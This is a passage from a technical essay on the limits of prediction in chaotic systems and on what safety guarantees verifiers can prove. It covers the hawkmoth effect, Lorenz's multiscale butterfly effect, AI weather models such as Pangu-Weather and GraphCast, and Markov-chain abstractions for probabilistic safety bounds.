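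Their example is an imaginary pond. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that the density changes from one week to the next by the logistic map,

r → 4r(1 − r),

while the true rule is

r → 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5)(r − 2r³ + r⁴).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 points near one density, advanced them under each rule, and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they were almost completely separate, so the forecaster gave tiny probabilities to the outcomes that occurred and high ones to others. When they repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting distributions, the forecaster's eight-week probabilities roughly matched the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

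Even the four-week forecasts were expensive to rely on. The team imagined a casino that used them to set its odds, and nine gamblers who knew no more than the casino did. Each gambler bet a tenth of their money whenever an event's stated probability fell in a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had increased their money at least tenfold. In the 2,048 repetitions, most casinos started with £1,000,000 and went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than about 40.

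The timing is what the horizon formula would lead one to expect. The logistic map's exponent is ln 2, so it doubles an error each week on average. Errors of up to 0.005 per week can then add up to about

0.005(2ⁿ − 1)

after n weeks. This is 0.075 after four weeks, more than the width of two bins, and over 1 after eight weeks, which is the pond's entire range. By this measure, 0.005 is not a small error.

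The forecaster's probabilities misled because the 1,024 points represented only uncertainty about the starting density. If the forecaster had known that the rule could be wrong by up to 0.005, they could have let every point shift by any amount up to 0.005 at each step. The resulting set of densities would always have contained the true one, as a sound over-approximation must, but by about the eighth week it would have covered most of the range and been almost uninformative. Frigg and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe uninformative and misleading forecasts as "very different vices".

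Frigg and colleagues consider a related remedy, assigning a probability to every possible model and averaging the forecasts. They reject it because nobody can say what the class of all possible models contains, or which probabilities to give its members. A set of permitted errors needs no such probabilities, but it does need a proved limit on the error, which few modellers outside engineering have. Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest instead that the casino offer less generous odds. When it treated no event as less likely than one in five, it stopped losing money to any of the gamblers.

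### How far the pond example generalises

Frigg and colleagues use *structural stability* to extend the argument beyond one pond. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its runs intact, so that a continuous relabelling of states turns the old runs into the new ones. In the 1960s the mathematician Stephen Smale showed that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is structurally stable. They call the step from instability to bad probabilities plausible, but say they know of no rigorous proof.

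In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) argue that this conclusion is too broad and that most of the claims are overstated. They read the case for it as an analogy from examples like the pond to climate models, and argue that the two differ in ways that matter for many climate predictions. Their objection weakens the general conclusion but does not affect the calculation for the pond.

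*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) raises a more mathematical objection. (Frigg and colleagues call the damage done by slightly wrong equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.) A positive Lyapunov exponent gives the speed at which a starting error grows, but a lack of structural stability implies no particular speed or size of error, so the resulting errors may be small or take a very long time to appear. Nabergall and colleagues also argue that the largest error in one step is a poor measure of how close two models are. They accept that errors in the equations sometimes ruin a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but think modellers have to find out case by case whether this happens.

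The pond example supports their point about structural stability. Both of its rules send densities of 0 and 1 to 0, send one half to 1, and rise and fall exactly once in between. For rules of this kind, a standard theorem guarantees a relabelling of states that turns one into the other. The two rules therefore produce the same overall pattern of runs, but the forecasts still fail. For every true run, some run of the forecaster's rule stays within a few thousandths of it for ever, but that run starts from a slightly different density, and the forecaster has no way of knowing which. So even a proof of structural stability would not by itself give a verifier an error bound.

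Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, points out that a model without structural stability may settle into different long-run behaviour from the real system, which can make its projections unreliable even if nobody can say how fast the error grows. However, Smale's theorem allows whole classes of climate models to be structurally stable. Lam finds that both sides agree that errors in the equations are a real worry in some cases, and disagree mainly about how many. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail, and make their claim about structurally unstable models.

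Someone proving that a system is safe doesn't need to know whether dangerous cases are common, because the proof has to bound the error in that particular system.

### Reading the horizon of a learned model

Developers of learned forecasters often report how many Lyapunov times their predictions stay accurate. This allows comparison of fast and slow systems, but the number also depends on the size of the starting errors and how much error the test accepts. If the starting errors are 1% of the system's range and the test accepts errors of up to 30%, even a model with perfect equations stays accurate for only about ln 30 ≈ 3.4 Lyapunov times. With starting errors of 0.01%, it would stay accurate for about 8.

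The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate roughly how accurate a learned model is. If the model starts from exact data and its error takes 8 Lyapunov times to reach 30%, its own errors have about the same effect as a starting error of 0.01%. It would have to be about 3,000 times as accurate to stay below 30% for 16 Lyapunov times. A horizon measured this way is usually an average over many starting states, and it may be much shorter for some of them, such as those near the Lorenz system's resting state.

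The prediction horizons that can be proved for learned models are even shorter. The two Lorenz networks that Mathiesen and colleagues compared provably agree to within 0.6. Suppose this limit applies to their rates of change per time unit, and that the networks amplify differences as the Lorenz equations do. At the average growth rate, their predictions from the same starting state would then take about one time unit to move 1 apart. At the worst-case rate of 14.0, the predictions are guaranteed to stay within 1 of each other for only 0.23 time units, less than a third of one turn. Proving agreement to within 0.06 would extend this guarantee to 0.39 time units.

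## Checking whether small scales limit what large-scale models can say

In Lorenz's system of three equations, every thousandfold improvement in the starting data extends a forecast by the same 7.6 time units, so with good enough data one could predict any distance ahead. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. It contains motions of many sizes, from storm systems a thousand kilometres across to eddies (swirls of air) of a few centimetres, and the small ones change faster. Error in the smallest eddies spreads to larger and larger ones, and reaches the storms after a time that hardly depends on how small the error was at the start.

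Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that Lorenz used "the butterfly effect" to mean a limit on how far ahead a model can forecast, however fine its detail, and that his three-equation system is too simple to show it. Suppose a weather model divides the air into boxes and forecasts storms seven days ahead, and that its only error comes from treating the air inside each box as uniform. Each halving of the box size adds smaller motions to the model. If errors in these motions double twice as fast as errors in the next larger ones, the first halving extends the forecast by only 3.5 days and the second by 1.75 days. Infinitely many halvings would bring the total to 14 days.

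### Adding up the steps

Palmer's factor of one half is only an illustration. We can find the factor for turbulence from an eddy's *turnover time*, which is its size ℓ divided by the typical speed of the air in it. In Kolmogorov's standard theory of turbulence, this speed is proportional to ℓ^(1/3). The turnover time is therefore proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

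Suppose error needs one turnover time to spread into eddies of a given size from those half as large. Let T be the turnover time of the largest eddies. If a model is correct down to eddies that are n halvings smaller, and wrong about everything below, its forecast of the largest eddies lasts for about

T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … + 0.63ⁿ).

However large n is, this never exceeds T/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7T. If the largest eddies are 1,000 km across and turn over in one day, the horizons are:

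| Halvings | Smallest eddies in the model | Horizon in turbulence (days) | Horizon if all sizes turn over in one day (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 km | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 500 km | 1.63 | 2 |
| 3 | 125 km | 2.28 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 km | 2.53 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 km | 2.69 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 m | 2.70 | 21 |

The tenth halving adds 14 minutes, and all the later ones together add 24. In the last column the turnover time doesn't shorten, and each halving adds a full day.

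This changes how much a better bottom level can improve a stack of models. A more accurate bottom level always lowers the total error in the chain formula, though sometimes only slightly. But in turbulence, even a perfect model of everything smaller than a kilometre would extend the top level's forecast by less than half an hour.

The column that applies depends on how the flow's energy is divided among eddy sizes. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of length) is proportional to k^(−p), the turnover time is proportional to ℓ^((3−p)/2). Kolmogorov's turbulence has p = 5/3, which gives the exponent of 2/3 used above. With p = 3 the exponent is zero, so small eddies take as long to turn over as large ones. The horizon is finite if p is below 3 and may be unlimited if p is above 3, a dividing line that *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang,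 Sun and colleagues, 2019) traces to Lorenz's own paper.

According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with results for p = 5/3. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among a large number of small motions can make the large ones more rather than less predictable.

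### What is proved, and what thermal noise can do

If no improvement could extend a forecast's horizon, the forecast wouldn't depend continuously on its starting state. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, distinguish this from ordinary chaos, in which a small enough starting error leads to only a small error at any chosen time. Nobody knows whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, lose this continuity. Palmer notes that the problem is related to one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems.

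The answer may matter less for forecasting than it seems to. Viscosity smooths out very small eddies, so the series stops at some smallest size. In air near the ground, that size is typically about half a millimetre, and the turnover time there is about 0.02 seconds. Errors much smaller than the smallest eddies grow at a single rate, so the horizon formula for a single exponent applies again. If they grow by a factor of e in each turnover time, every tenfold improvement in the data adds about a twentieth of a second, and gaining one day would take nearly two million such improvements. The horizon is then unlimited in principle, but nobody could improve the data enough to make use of that.

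Moving molecules also disturb the air constantly, so two identical rooms of air wouldn't stay identical. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, tested how far this disturbance spreads. They took figures for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where the coefficient of the noise term in the equations is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Simulating the full equations would have taken far too much computation, so they used a *shell model*, which represents all the eddies of one size by a single complex number. Each shell stands for eddies half the size of those in the previous shell and exchanges energy with its neighbours.

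Many runs of the model, started from the same state but with different random noise, came to differ first in the smallest eddies and then in larger and larger ones. Eddies of 10 cm or more became random after 3.4 times their turnover time, close to the 2.7 that the series predicts. By these figures, 1-metre eddies become random after about 10 seconds and 1-kilometre eddies after about 17 minutes. Weaker noise doesn't delay this, as long as it stays above an extremely low threshold.

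The differences in speed were also 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the noise could have caused directly. Two kinds of noise produced the same probability distribution of speeds, so the noise triggers the randomness but does not determine the distribution.

This is good evidence about the shell model but weaker evidence about air, because Bandak and colleagues chose starting states that already had energy at every size, and they present their result as unconfirmed for the Navier–Stokes equations. In *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) object to the popular story for a different reason: a butterfly is so small that molecular friction stops the motion it causes before a tornado could result. But friction alone can't settle whether such small disturbances grow, because the shell model includes friction and its runs still separate.

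### How far ahead a weather forecast can reach

Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit for real weather at middle latitudes, using the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts at a resolution of about 9 km. From each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016, they made ten 20-day forecasts whose starting states differed as much as today's measurement errors allow. They then repeated the forecasts with starting differences a tenth as large. Every run used the same model, so model errors did not contribute to the differences between forecasts.

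With today's differences, the forecasts were no more alike than unrelated weather after 10 to 12 days, compared with 14 to 15 days with the smaller differences. For example, one 15-day forecast for early January 2016 predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe, which actually had a severe cold spell, and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly warm.

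The timing also shows that small errors grow faster. Error energy, which is proportional to the square of the error in wind speed, took 3 to 4 days to grow a hundredfold and reach today's level. It then took another 10 to 12 days to grow by nearly the same factor. Part of that slowdown occurs because error can't grow beyond the range of possible weather.

To see what still better data would achieve, Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation

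dE/dt = (aE + b)(1 − E),

where E is the error energy as a fraction of its maximum. The constant a describes growth within large weather systems, and b describes error arriving from small scales. When they lowered the starting error in this equation to 10⁻¹⁰, the horizon hardly changed, and they suggest that further improvements might add only hours or even minutes. But this conclusion is partly built into the equation. Because b is constant, error grows even when E is exactly zero, whereas two identical runs of the same deterministic model would stay identical. The measured gain of 3 to 5 days from tenfold better data is firmer evidence.

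A single figure for "the weather" also hides large differences between sizes. In the runs with nearly perfect starting data, error reached its maximum in:

| Horizontal scale | Time |
|---|---|
| Below 200 km | Less than 3 days |
| Below 400 km | Less than 5 days |
| Below 1,000 km | Less than 10 days |

All of these times are much longer than in the shell model, partly because the atmosphere doesn't behave like Kolmogorov's turbulence at every scale. Sun and Zhang's *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* describes an observed spectrum with p = 3 at the scale of large weather systems and p close to 5/3 only for smaller motions. Error therefore spreads quickly up through the small motions and then slows down. In a doctoral thesis on simplified turbulence models, Leung found that the p = 3 range also dampens error growth in the motions just below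 it in size. Fast growth may therefore appear only in global models that resolve a few kilometres, in which case Zhang and colleagues' 9 km model could have missed some of it. However, when they ran one pair of forecasts in an American model with a 3 km grid, the error grew at about the same rate.

Present forecasts may also be limited by errors at large scales rather than small ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined detailed forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were strongest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that this is often what limits such forecasts. Large eddies contain much more energy, so a small percentage error in them can matter as much as knowing nothing about small ones. In Kolmogorov's model of turbulence, eddies 1,000 km across move ten times as fast as eddies 1 km across, so a 10% error in the speed of the large ones is as big as the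 entire speed of the small ones. Until that large-scale error is gone, better measurements of large-scale winds can extend forecasts.

### AI weather models that lack the effect

Learned weather models now rival or outperform physics-based ones on many measures of forecast accuracy. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig checked whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the butterfly effect. As Palmer recounts, they used two starting states that differed by a thousandth of a typical measurement error. The difference grew very quickly at first in physics-based models, but not in Pangu-Weather.

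Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leaves out small and fast motions. They tested this explanation on a system of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, had no butterfly effect, and its error-growth exponent for those variables was about an eighth of the true one. A network of the same design trained on the full data reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

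Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, showed a similar trade-off. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network repeatedly on its own output, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the effect. The 1-hour network amplified tiny differences quickly but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the 1-hour network also runs 24 times as often and adds its own error each time. The 1-hour network also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the fast growth they saw in it is the real effect.

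Newer AI models generate many forecasts from the same data to show how uncertain the weather is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these models with a physics-based set of forecasts over five days. In all four, differences between forecasts moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. The paper reports that the models still struggle to reproduce the fast initial growth at small scales. At 400 km, however, only NeuralGCM-ENS could be tested for this growth, because the other three models started with differences that were already as large as they could get. NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of that maximum, but its differences shrank for a few hours and then levelled off. The comparison used only one starting date.

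An AI model can forecast well without the effect because today's starting errors are large, and large errors grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. But the omission matters to someone using the AI model to estimate the benefit of better sensors. In GraphCast, another learned model, small differences eventually double about once a day. At that rate, reducing the starting error tenfold would extend the forecast by 3.3 days, roughly what Zhang and colleagues found. Reducing it by another factor of 100 would add 6.6 more days, but their fitted equation gives a few hours at most.

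The doubling time for GraphCast comes from *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), in which Vonich and Hakim question whether there is a two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted GraphCast's starting data until its forecast matched the observed weather over the next 14 days. This cut the squared error at day ten by 86% on average, and no case failed. In 61 cases they fitted up to 32 days of weather and obtained useful forecasts of pressure patterns for 27.5 days. They conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

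But the adjustment used the outcome that a forecast is supposed to predict, and could change around ten million numbers to match that outcome. In the fish pond example, the slightly wrong rule also had a run that stayed close to the truth forever, but the forecaster had no way to find its starting point in advance. When the starting data were fitted to 14 days of weather, error after day 14 grew much as in a new forecast and reached the level of the unadjusted forecasts near day 30. The extra accuracy therefore lasted about 16 days beyond the last observation used, which is compatible with a limit of around two weeks.

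Some of the adjustment may have corrected real errors in the data. On average, it strengthened the tropical circulation, which independent measurements suggest the original data underestimates. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to Pangu-Weather, that model's day-four error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast. Their finding that a good starting state exists within the model is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results on how quickly nearby states separate.

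### The term for what a model omits

If a coarse model leaves out small motions, it has to represent their effect in some other way. In the 1960s the physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out what an exact replacement looks like. Let x be the variables that the coarse model keeps. Then

dx/dt = R(x(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(x(t − s), s) ds + F(t).

R depends only on the present state. The integral is a *memory* term, where K gives the present effect of the value x had a time s ago. F depends on the starting values of the omitted variables. Someone who can see only x doesn't know these values, so F looks like random noise, even if nothing in the full system is random.

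Suppose a battery model tracks each cell's surface temperature but not its core temperature. Two cells have equally warm surfaces, but one was charging hard ten minutes ago and still has a hot core, so its surface will soon be warmer than the other's. The memory term uses earlier surface temperatures to account for this, and F accounts for any heat already in the core when the record began.

The equation is exact, but calculating K and F exactly is usually as hard as running the full model. The equation is still useful because it shows which parts of the omitted detail a proof has to bound. If the influence of the past falls by a factor of e every five minutes, ignoring everything older than half an hour omits about a quarter of a percent of that influence. F can enter the model as an unknown input with a proved maximum size, which makes the result a sound over-approximation.

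Weather models use a looser version of the same idea. According to Palmer, the butterfly effect means that deterministic formulas cannot consistently represent the omitted processes. Forecasters first added a random term for these processes in 1999, and most weather models now have one, though many climate models still do not. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest the Mori–Zwanzig equation as a starting point for restoring what AI models lose when they are trained on coarse data.

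### When the small scales can be left out

Most coarse laws work far better than the series for turbulence would suggest. A molecule of air collides with another about every ten-billionth of a second, and errors in the molecules' positions grow at a similar rate. The air pressure in a room is still easy to predict, because even a cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and random variation changes their number by only about six parts in a billion.

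A wide gap in time scales, which physicists call *scale separation*, also helps. Heat spreads through a solid cell casing over seconds or minutes, while its atoms vibrate trillions of times a second. The memory term then covers such a short time that an engineer can replace it with a constant, the casing's thermal conductivity, and what remains of F averages out almost completely. Turbulence has no such gap. Wherever a model cuts off the small scales, the largest eddies it omits take nearly two-thirds as long to turn over as the smallest ones it keeps, so the memory lasts about as long as the changes the model is meant to predict.

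Some fast motions barely affect the result, so a model can safely leave them out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the example of sound waves, which many weather models remove from their equations to save computing time. The small motions missing from the AI models' training data affect weather much more than sound waves do.

An engineer can test whether a system has a finite prediction horizon by running a detailed model twice, with starting states that differ only in the smallest motions. The engineer records how long the two runs agree, within tolerance, on the quantity in the safety specification, then repeats the test, making the initial difference ten times smaller each time. If each reduction adds the same amount of time, a single exponent describes the error growth. If the reductions add four hours, then two, then one, all further reductions together will probably add only about one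 more hour.

The test should use a physics-based model, because a learned model may have lost the fast growth of small errors in training. It should also be repeated on a finer grid, in case the first grid omitted the motions that matter. Using only the system's largest Lyapunov exponent would be misleading, because it may describe small motions that never affect the safety-relevant quantity. For a gas, for example, it would wrongly suggest that pressure can't be predicted even a microsecond ahead.

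Such runs can't prove an error bound, because other starting states may separate faster, but they can rule one out. If two runs of the detailed model are both consistent with the measurements and end up 12 °C apart, any single prediction is off by at least 6 °C for one of them.

For the battery, the most chaotic part is probably the cooling air. Its small eddies become unpredictable within seconds, but the pack warms and cools over minutes and responds mainly to their average. Suppose the engineers can prove, without predicting individual eddies, that turbulence never changes the pack's temperature by more than 0.2 °C a minute. Even if turbulence always acts in the same direction, the error added per minute rises only from 0.17 to 0.37 °C. With a growth factor of 0.9, the total error then levels off at 3.7 °C, within the 5 °C margin.

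A fault inside a cell is different because no average over the pack will reveal it beforehand. A microscopic metal filament, for example, can cause a short circuit that heats the whole cell. The pack model therefore needs an extra term that allows a sudden release of heat in any cell at any time, up to a maximum that engineers have established by other means.

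## Choosing what to promise: a path, a set of states or a probability

When errors grow exponentially, a verifier can't promise where a system will be in the distant future, but may still be able to promise that the system stays within a certain set of states, or that the chance of an unsafe state is small. We can compare these promises on one of the simplest chaotic systems.

The *doubling map* doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.3 leads to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If we bend the numbers from 0 to 1 into a circle of circumference 1, the map doubles every small gap between points at each step. We treat the arc from 0.70 to 0.71 as unsafe.

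Suppose the starting point lies in a known interval of width 2^(−20), about one part in a million. After 14 steps the possible states fill an interval of length 0.016, which is longer than the unsafe arc. After 20 steps they fill the whole circle, so the set-based bound is sound but rules nothing out. Better computation can't narrow the bound, because every point in the arc can be reached from some starting point in the interval.

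A probability can be more informative. If the start is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, then after 20 steps the state is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, and its chance of being in the arc is 0.01. But nobody can check this assumption. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the position after 50 steps depends on the 51st and later digits of the starting number, which can't be measured.

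### Noise with and without known probabilities

Random noise at each step makes that assumption unnecessary. Suppose that after every doubling, the state shifts by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −2^(−21) to 2^(−21), or about half a millionth either way. The first shift is spread evenly over a width of 2^(−20). After twenty more doublings it is spread evenly over the whole circle, and adding the later, independent shifts keeps the distribution even. From step 21 onwards, the chance of being in the arc is therefore exactly 0.01, whatever the starting point. With noise of another smooth shape, such as a bell curve, the chance settles very close to 0.01.

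Now suppose the engineers know only the range of the shifts. For any starting point, some first shift within that range puts the state in the middle of the arc 20 doublings later. The *upper probability*, the highest chance that any permitted noise could produce, is then one and the lower probability is zero, so the engineers can no longer promise anything, even though the system is the same.

Partial knowledge of the probabilities may not help either. Suppose the engineers can prove that no shift is more than four times as likely as under even noise. An adversary who sees the state may then confine each shift to any quarter of the range, as long as the shift falls at random within that quarter. The adversary can still bring the state within a quarter of a millionth of any chosen point after 21 steps, so the upper probability is still one. The nearest starting point that would lead exactly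 to the target is at most 2^(−22) away, and the adversary pushes the state towards the path from that point at every step. Doubling can enlarge the gap to 2^(−21), but the push always brings it back to at most 2^(−22).

### Why errors in probabilities add up slowly

Limiting the noise by *total-variation distance* works much better. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a model gives the arc a probability of 0.01 and its distance from the true distribution is at most 0.002, the true probability is at most 0.012.

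A further random step never increases this distance. If two distributions are a distance D apart, we can draw one state from each jointly so that the two states differ with probability D. When the states are equal, we use the same random outcome for both and they stay equal, so after the step they still differ with probability at most D.

The model's step is usually slightly wrong too. Let e be the largest total-variation distance between the real and the modelled next states when both start from the same state. By the triangle inequality,

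Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Dₜ + e,

so after n steps the error is at most ne. In the battery's temperature recursion, the factor a could be 1.1 and make the error explode. Here the factor is never above one, even in a chaotic system.

If the system forgets its past, the bound improves further. Let c be the largest total-variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two starting states in the model. This is the *contraction coefficient*. When the two jointly drawn states differ, their next states can still be drawn so that they coincide with probability at least 1 − c. Only a fraction c of the old error remains, so

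Dₜ₊₁ ≤ cDₜ + e.

This is the same recursion as for the battery, with c in place of a. So if the model starts from the right distribution and c is below one, the error never exceeds e/(1 − c). With e = 0.001 and c = 0.9, the error always stays below 0.01. With c = 1, the bound reaches one after 1,000 steps and is then no longer informative.

The doubling map with its tiny noise has c = 1 for a single step, because two distant states lead to ranges that don't overlap. But after 21 steps the starting state has no influence, so only the errors from the latest 21 steps matter, and the total is at most 21e however long the system runs.

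The same argument applies to a stack of levels. If two distributions pass through the same upper model, their total-variation distance can't grow, so the levels' own errors add without amplification factors. The hard part is proving that each e is small.

### What the noise model has to get right

Suppose the real doubling rule is off by one part in a hundred million (10^(−8)), in a way that may depend on the state. The noise is spread over a width of 2^(−20), and shifting it by that much moves about 1% of its probability outside its old range. So e is about 0.0105, and the bound of 21e is about 0.22, far more than the 0.01 the engineers wanted to promise. To keep the total error below 0.001, the rule has to be accurate to about 5 × 10^(−11).

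Less noise makes this harder. If the shifts were a thousand times smaller, the effect of the system's starting state would take only ten more steps to fade, but the same error in the rule would exceed the width of the noise, making e equal to one. The fish-pond example had no noise, so a rule wrong by only 0.005 could put all the probability in the wrong place after one step.

The noise also has to be random given everything that has happened so far. A fan can rattle more when the pack is hot, as long as the model includes this dependence. But if vibrations depend on an earlier charging pattern that the model doesn't include, the error e has to cover the worst effect that pattern could have.

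### Rarely unsafe and never unsafe

A probability of 0.01 at any given time is not a promise that the system will stay safe. If 100 steps are independent, the chance of at least one visit to the arc is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 1,000 steps, the chance of a visit is above 99.99%. The chance is lower if visits tend to cluster. For example, the doubling map sends 0 to itself, so a state that enters an unsafe arc of the same length centred on 0 has an even chance of still being there one step later. The chance of a visit to that arc in 100 steps is about 40%.

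Without information about how steps depend on one another, the only safe method is to add the probabilities of a visit at each step. Keeping the chance of any visit in a million steps below 1% would then require a probability of at most 10^(−8) at each step, and the error in the model's probabilities would have to be smaller still. For the doubling map, e would have to be below about 5 × 10^(−10). Supporting that figure statistically would take around six billion observed steps without an exception.

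The right promise depends on the harm. A battery that runs slightly too warm 1% of the time ages faster, and its owner may accept that. If running too warm could instead cause a fire, the relevant number is the probability that the battery ever enters the unsafe set during its life.

### Computing the chance of staying safe

Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures*, compute that number with a proved error. They divide the safe set A into cells, choose one point to represent each cell, and calculate the probabilities of moving from that point into every other cell. One further state stands for everything outside the safe set, and a run that enters it never returns. The result is a finite *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A computer can then work out the chance of staying inside A for N steps, and this differs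 from the true chance by at most

N · h · L(A) · δ.

Here L(A) is the volume of the safe set, and δ is the diameter of the largest cell. The constant h limits how fast the probability density of the next state can change as the present state changes. Treating a state as its cell's representative point changes that density by at most hδ everywhere, so it changes the probabilities by at most h·L(A)·δ in total. Each of the N steps adds at most this much error, and later steps do not magnify it.

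For the doubling map with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 0.1, h is about 48. The formula then requires about 470,000 cells to compute the chance of avoiding the arc for 100 steps with an error of at most 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.01, h and the number of cells are both a hundred times as large. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of Asarin and colleagues' pieces.

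Soudjani and Abate reduce the computation by using a separate h for each cell or pair of cells, and by repeatedly splitting the cell with the largest error across its longest side. One such split shortens the cell's diameter by at least 6% in six dimensions, compared with 21% in two. In their tests on random linear systems over 10 steps, the adaptive grid always needed fewer cells than a uniform one to reach the same error in two to four dimensions. With equal numbers of cells, the uniform grid could give an error bound above one, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than one. *StocHy* (2019), a software tool for verifying random processes, implements both kinds of grid.

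*Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (Soudjani and Abate, 2015) bounds the error in the whole distribution over time. Part of this error comes from ignoring unlikely states far from the rest. In the paper's example, where each step multiplies the state by a and adds noise, the resulting error in the density is multiplied by 1/a at each step. In an expanding system with a = 2, this density error halves at each step, while an error in a path doubles. But the range of possible states also doubles, so a small error in density can still add up to a large error in probability.

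Engineers who don't know the transition probabilities exactly can use ranges instead. *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete Time Stochastic Systems* (2015) builds *interval Markov chains*, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability, and a related model for systems with a controller. David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommends this kind of abstraction. He thinks finite computation can give sound probability bounds even for a model with infinitely many states, though the bounds may be too loose to justify using the AI.

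The doubling map shows how that can happen. If we divide the circle into 100 cells, the map stretches each cell over about two others. The chance of landing in either one can be anything from zero to one, depending on where the state lies in its cell. The interval chain has to allow for every case at every step, so an adversary can reach any cell in seven steps, and the upper probability of the arc is one. The engineers know the noise perfectly, but with cells this coarse they are back to uncertainty without probabilities. To avoid this, the cells must be much narrower than the noise, so even this single variable needs billions of them.

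### Systems with proved long-run statistics

Some chaotic systems have reliable statistics even without noise. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved this for Lorenz's three equations. Almost every run that starts near the *attractor*, the butterfly-shaped set where runs end up, has the same long-run averages. Tucker also proved that the attractor persists if the equations' coefficients change slightly.

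Much of the proof is a computer calculation. Tucker covered part of the plane z = 27 with small rectangles and followed each one until its runs came back to the plane. Every number was an interval, with its ends rounded outwards so that it always contained the exact value. The program split any rectangle that grew too large into smaller ones. The calculation showed that all the rectangles return inside the area they started from, except for the points that run into the resting state and never return. It also tracked the directions in which small differences grow, and showed that these differences grow fast enough to spread any small patch of starting states over the whole attractor.

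Runs that pass close to the resting state slow down so much that this method fails. For those runs, Tucker stopped the program and bounded the motion by hand, using a change of coordinates that makes the equations almost linear. The rest of the proof depends on the C++ programs being correct. *A verified ODE solver and the Lorenz attractor* later applied a theorem prover to the problem.

The main theorem doesn't give the probability of any particular region or the rate at which the averages settle, and both would matter for a safety case. It also applies to exact solutions rather than ordinary simulations. Yao claims in *Computed Chaos or Numerical Errors* that the statistics of computed Lorenz runs depend on the time step.

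For some systems, no algorithm can compute the long-run statistics. A system with rich enough behaviour can simulate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, cite examples with a single variable in which none of the long-run distributions can be computed. They prove that if noise also moves the state at each step to a random point within a distance ε, then for almost every ε, an algorithm can compute all the long-run distributions that don't break up into simpler ones.

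The time needed to compute the long-run distribution depends on the noise. If there is only one such distribution and the rule is quick to compute, the time to reach an accuracy of α grows at most as a power of 1/α, so each extra digit can multiply the time. For bell-shaped noise and a suitable rule, once the accuracy is finer than the noise, the time grows only as a power of the number of digits, because noise blurs everything below its own scale and its shape determines the distribution there. However, the constants in these results depend on the system and on ε, and may be enormous. The algorithms also need the exact distribution of the noise, so they don't help an engineer who knows only its range.

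### When a simulation can stand in for the real system

Most people estimate long-run statistics from one long simulation, even though rounding errors soon take it far from the true run. *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* (Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi, 1987) gives the example of a computer that keeps 50 binary digits while errors double at every step. After about 50 steps, the computed run should be unrelated to the true run from the same starting point.

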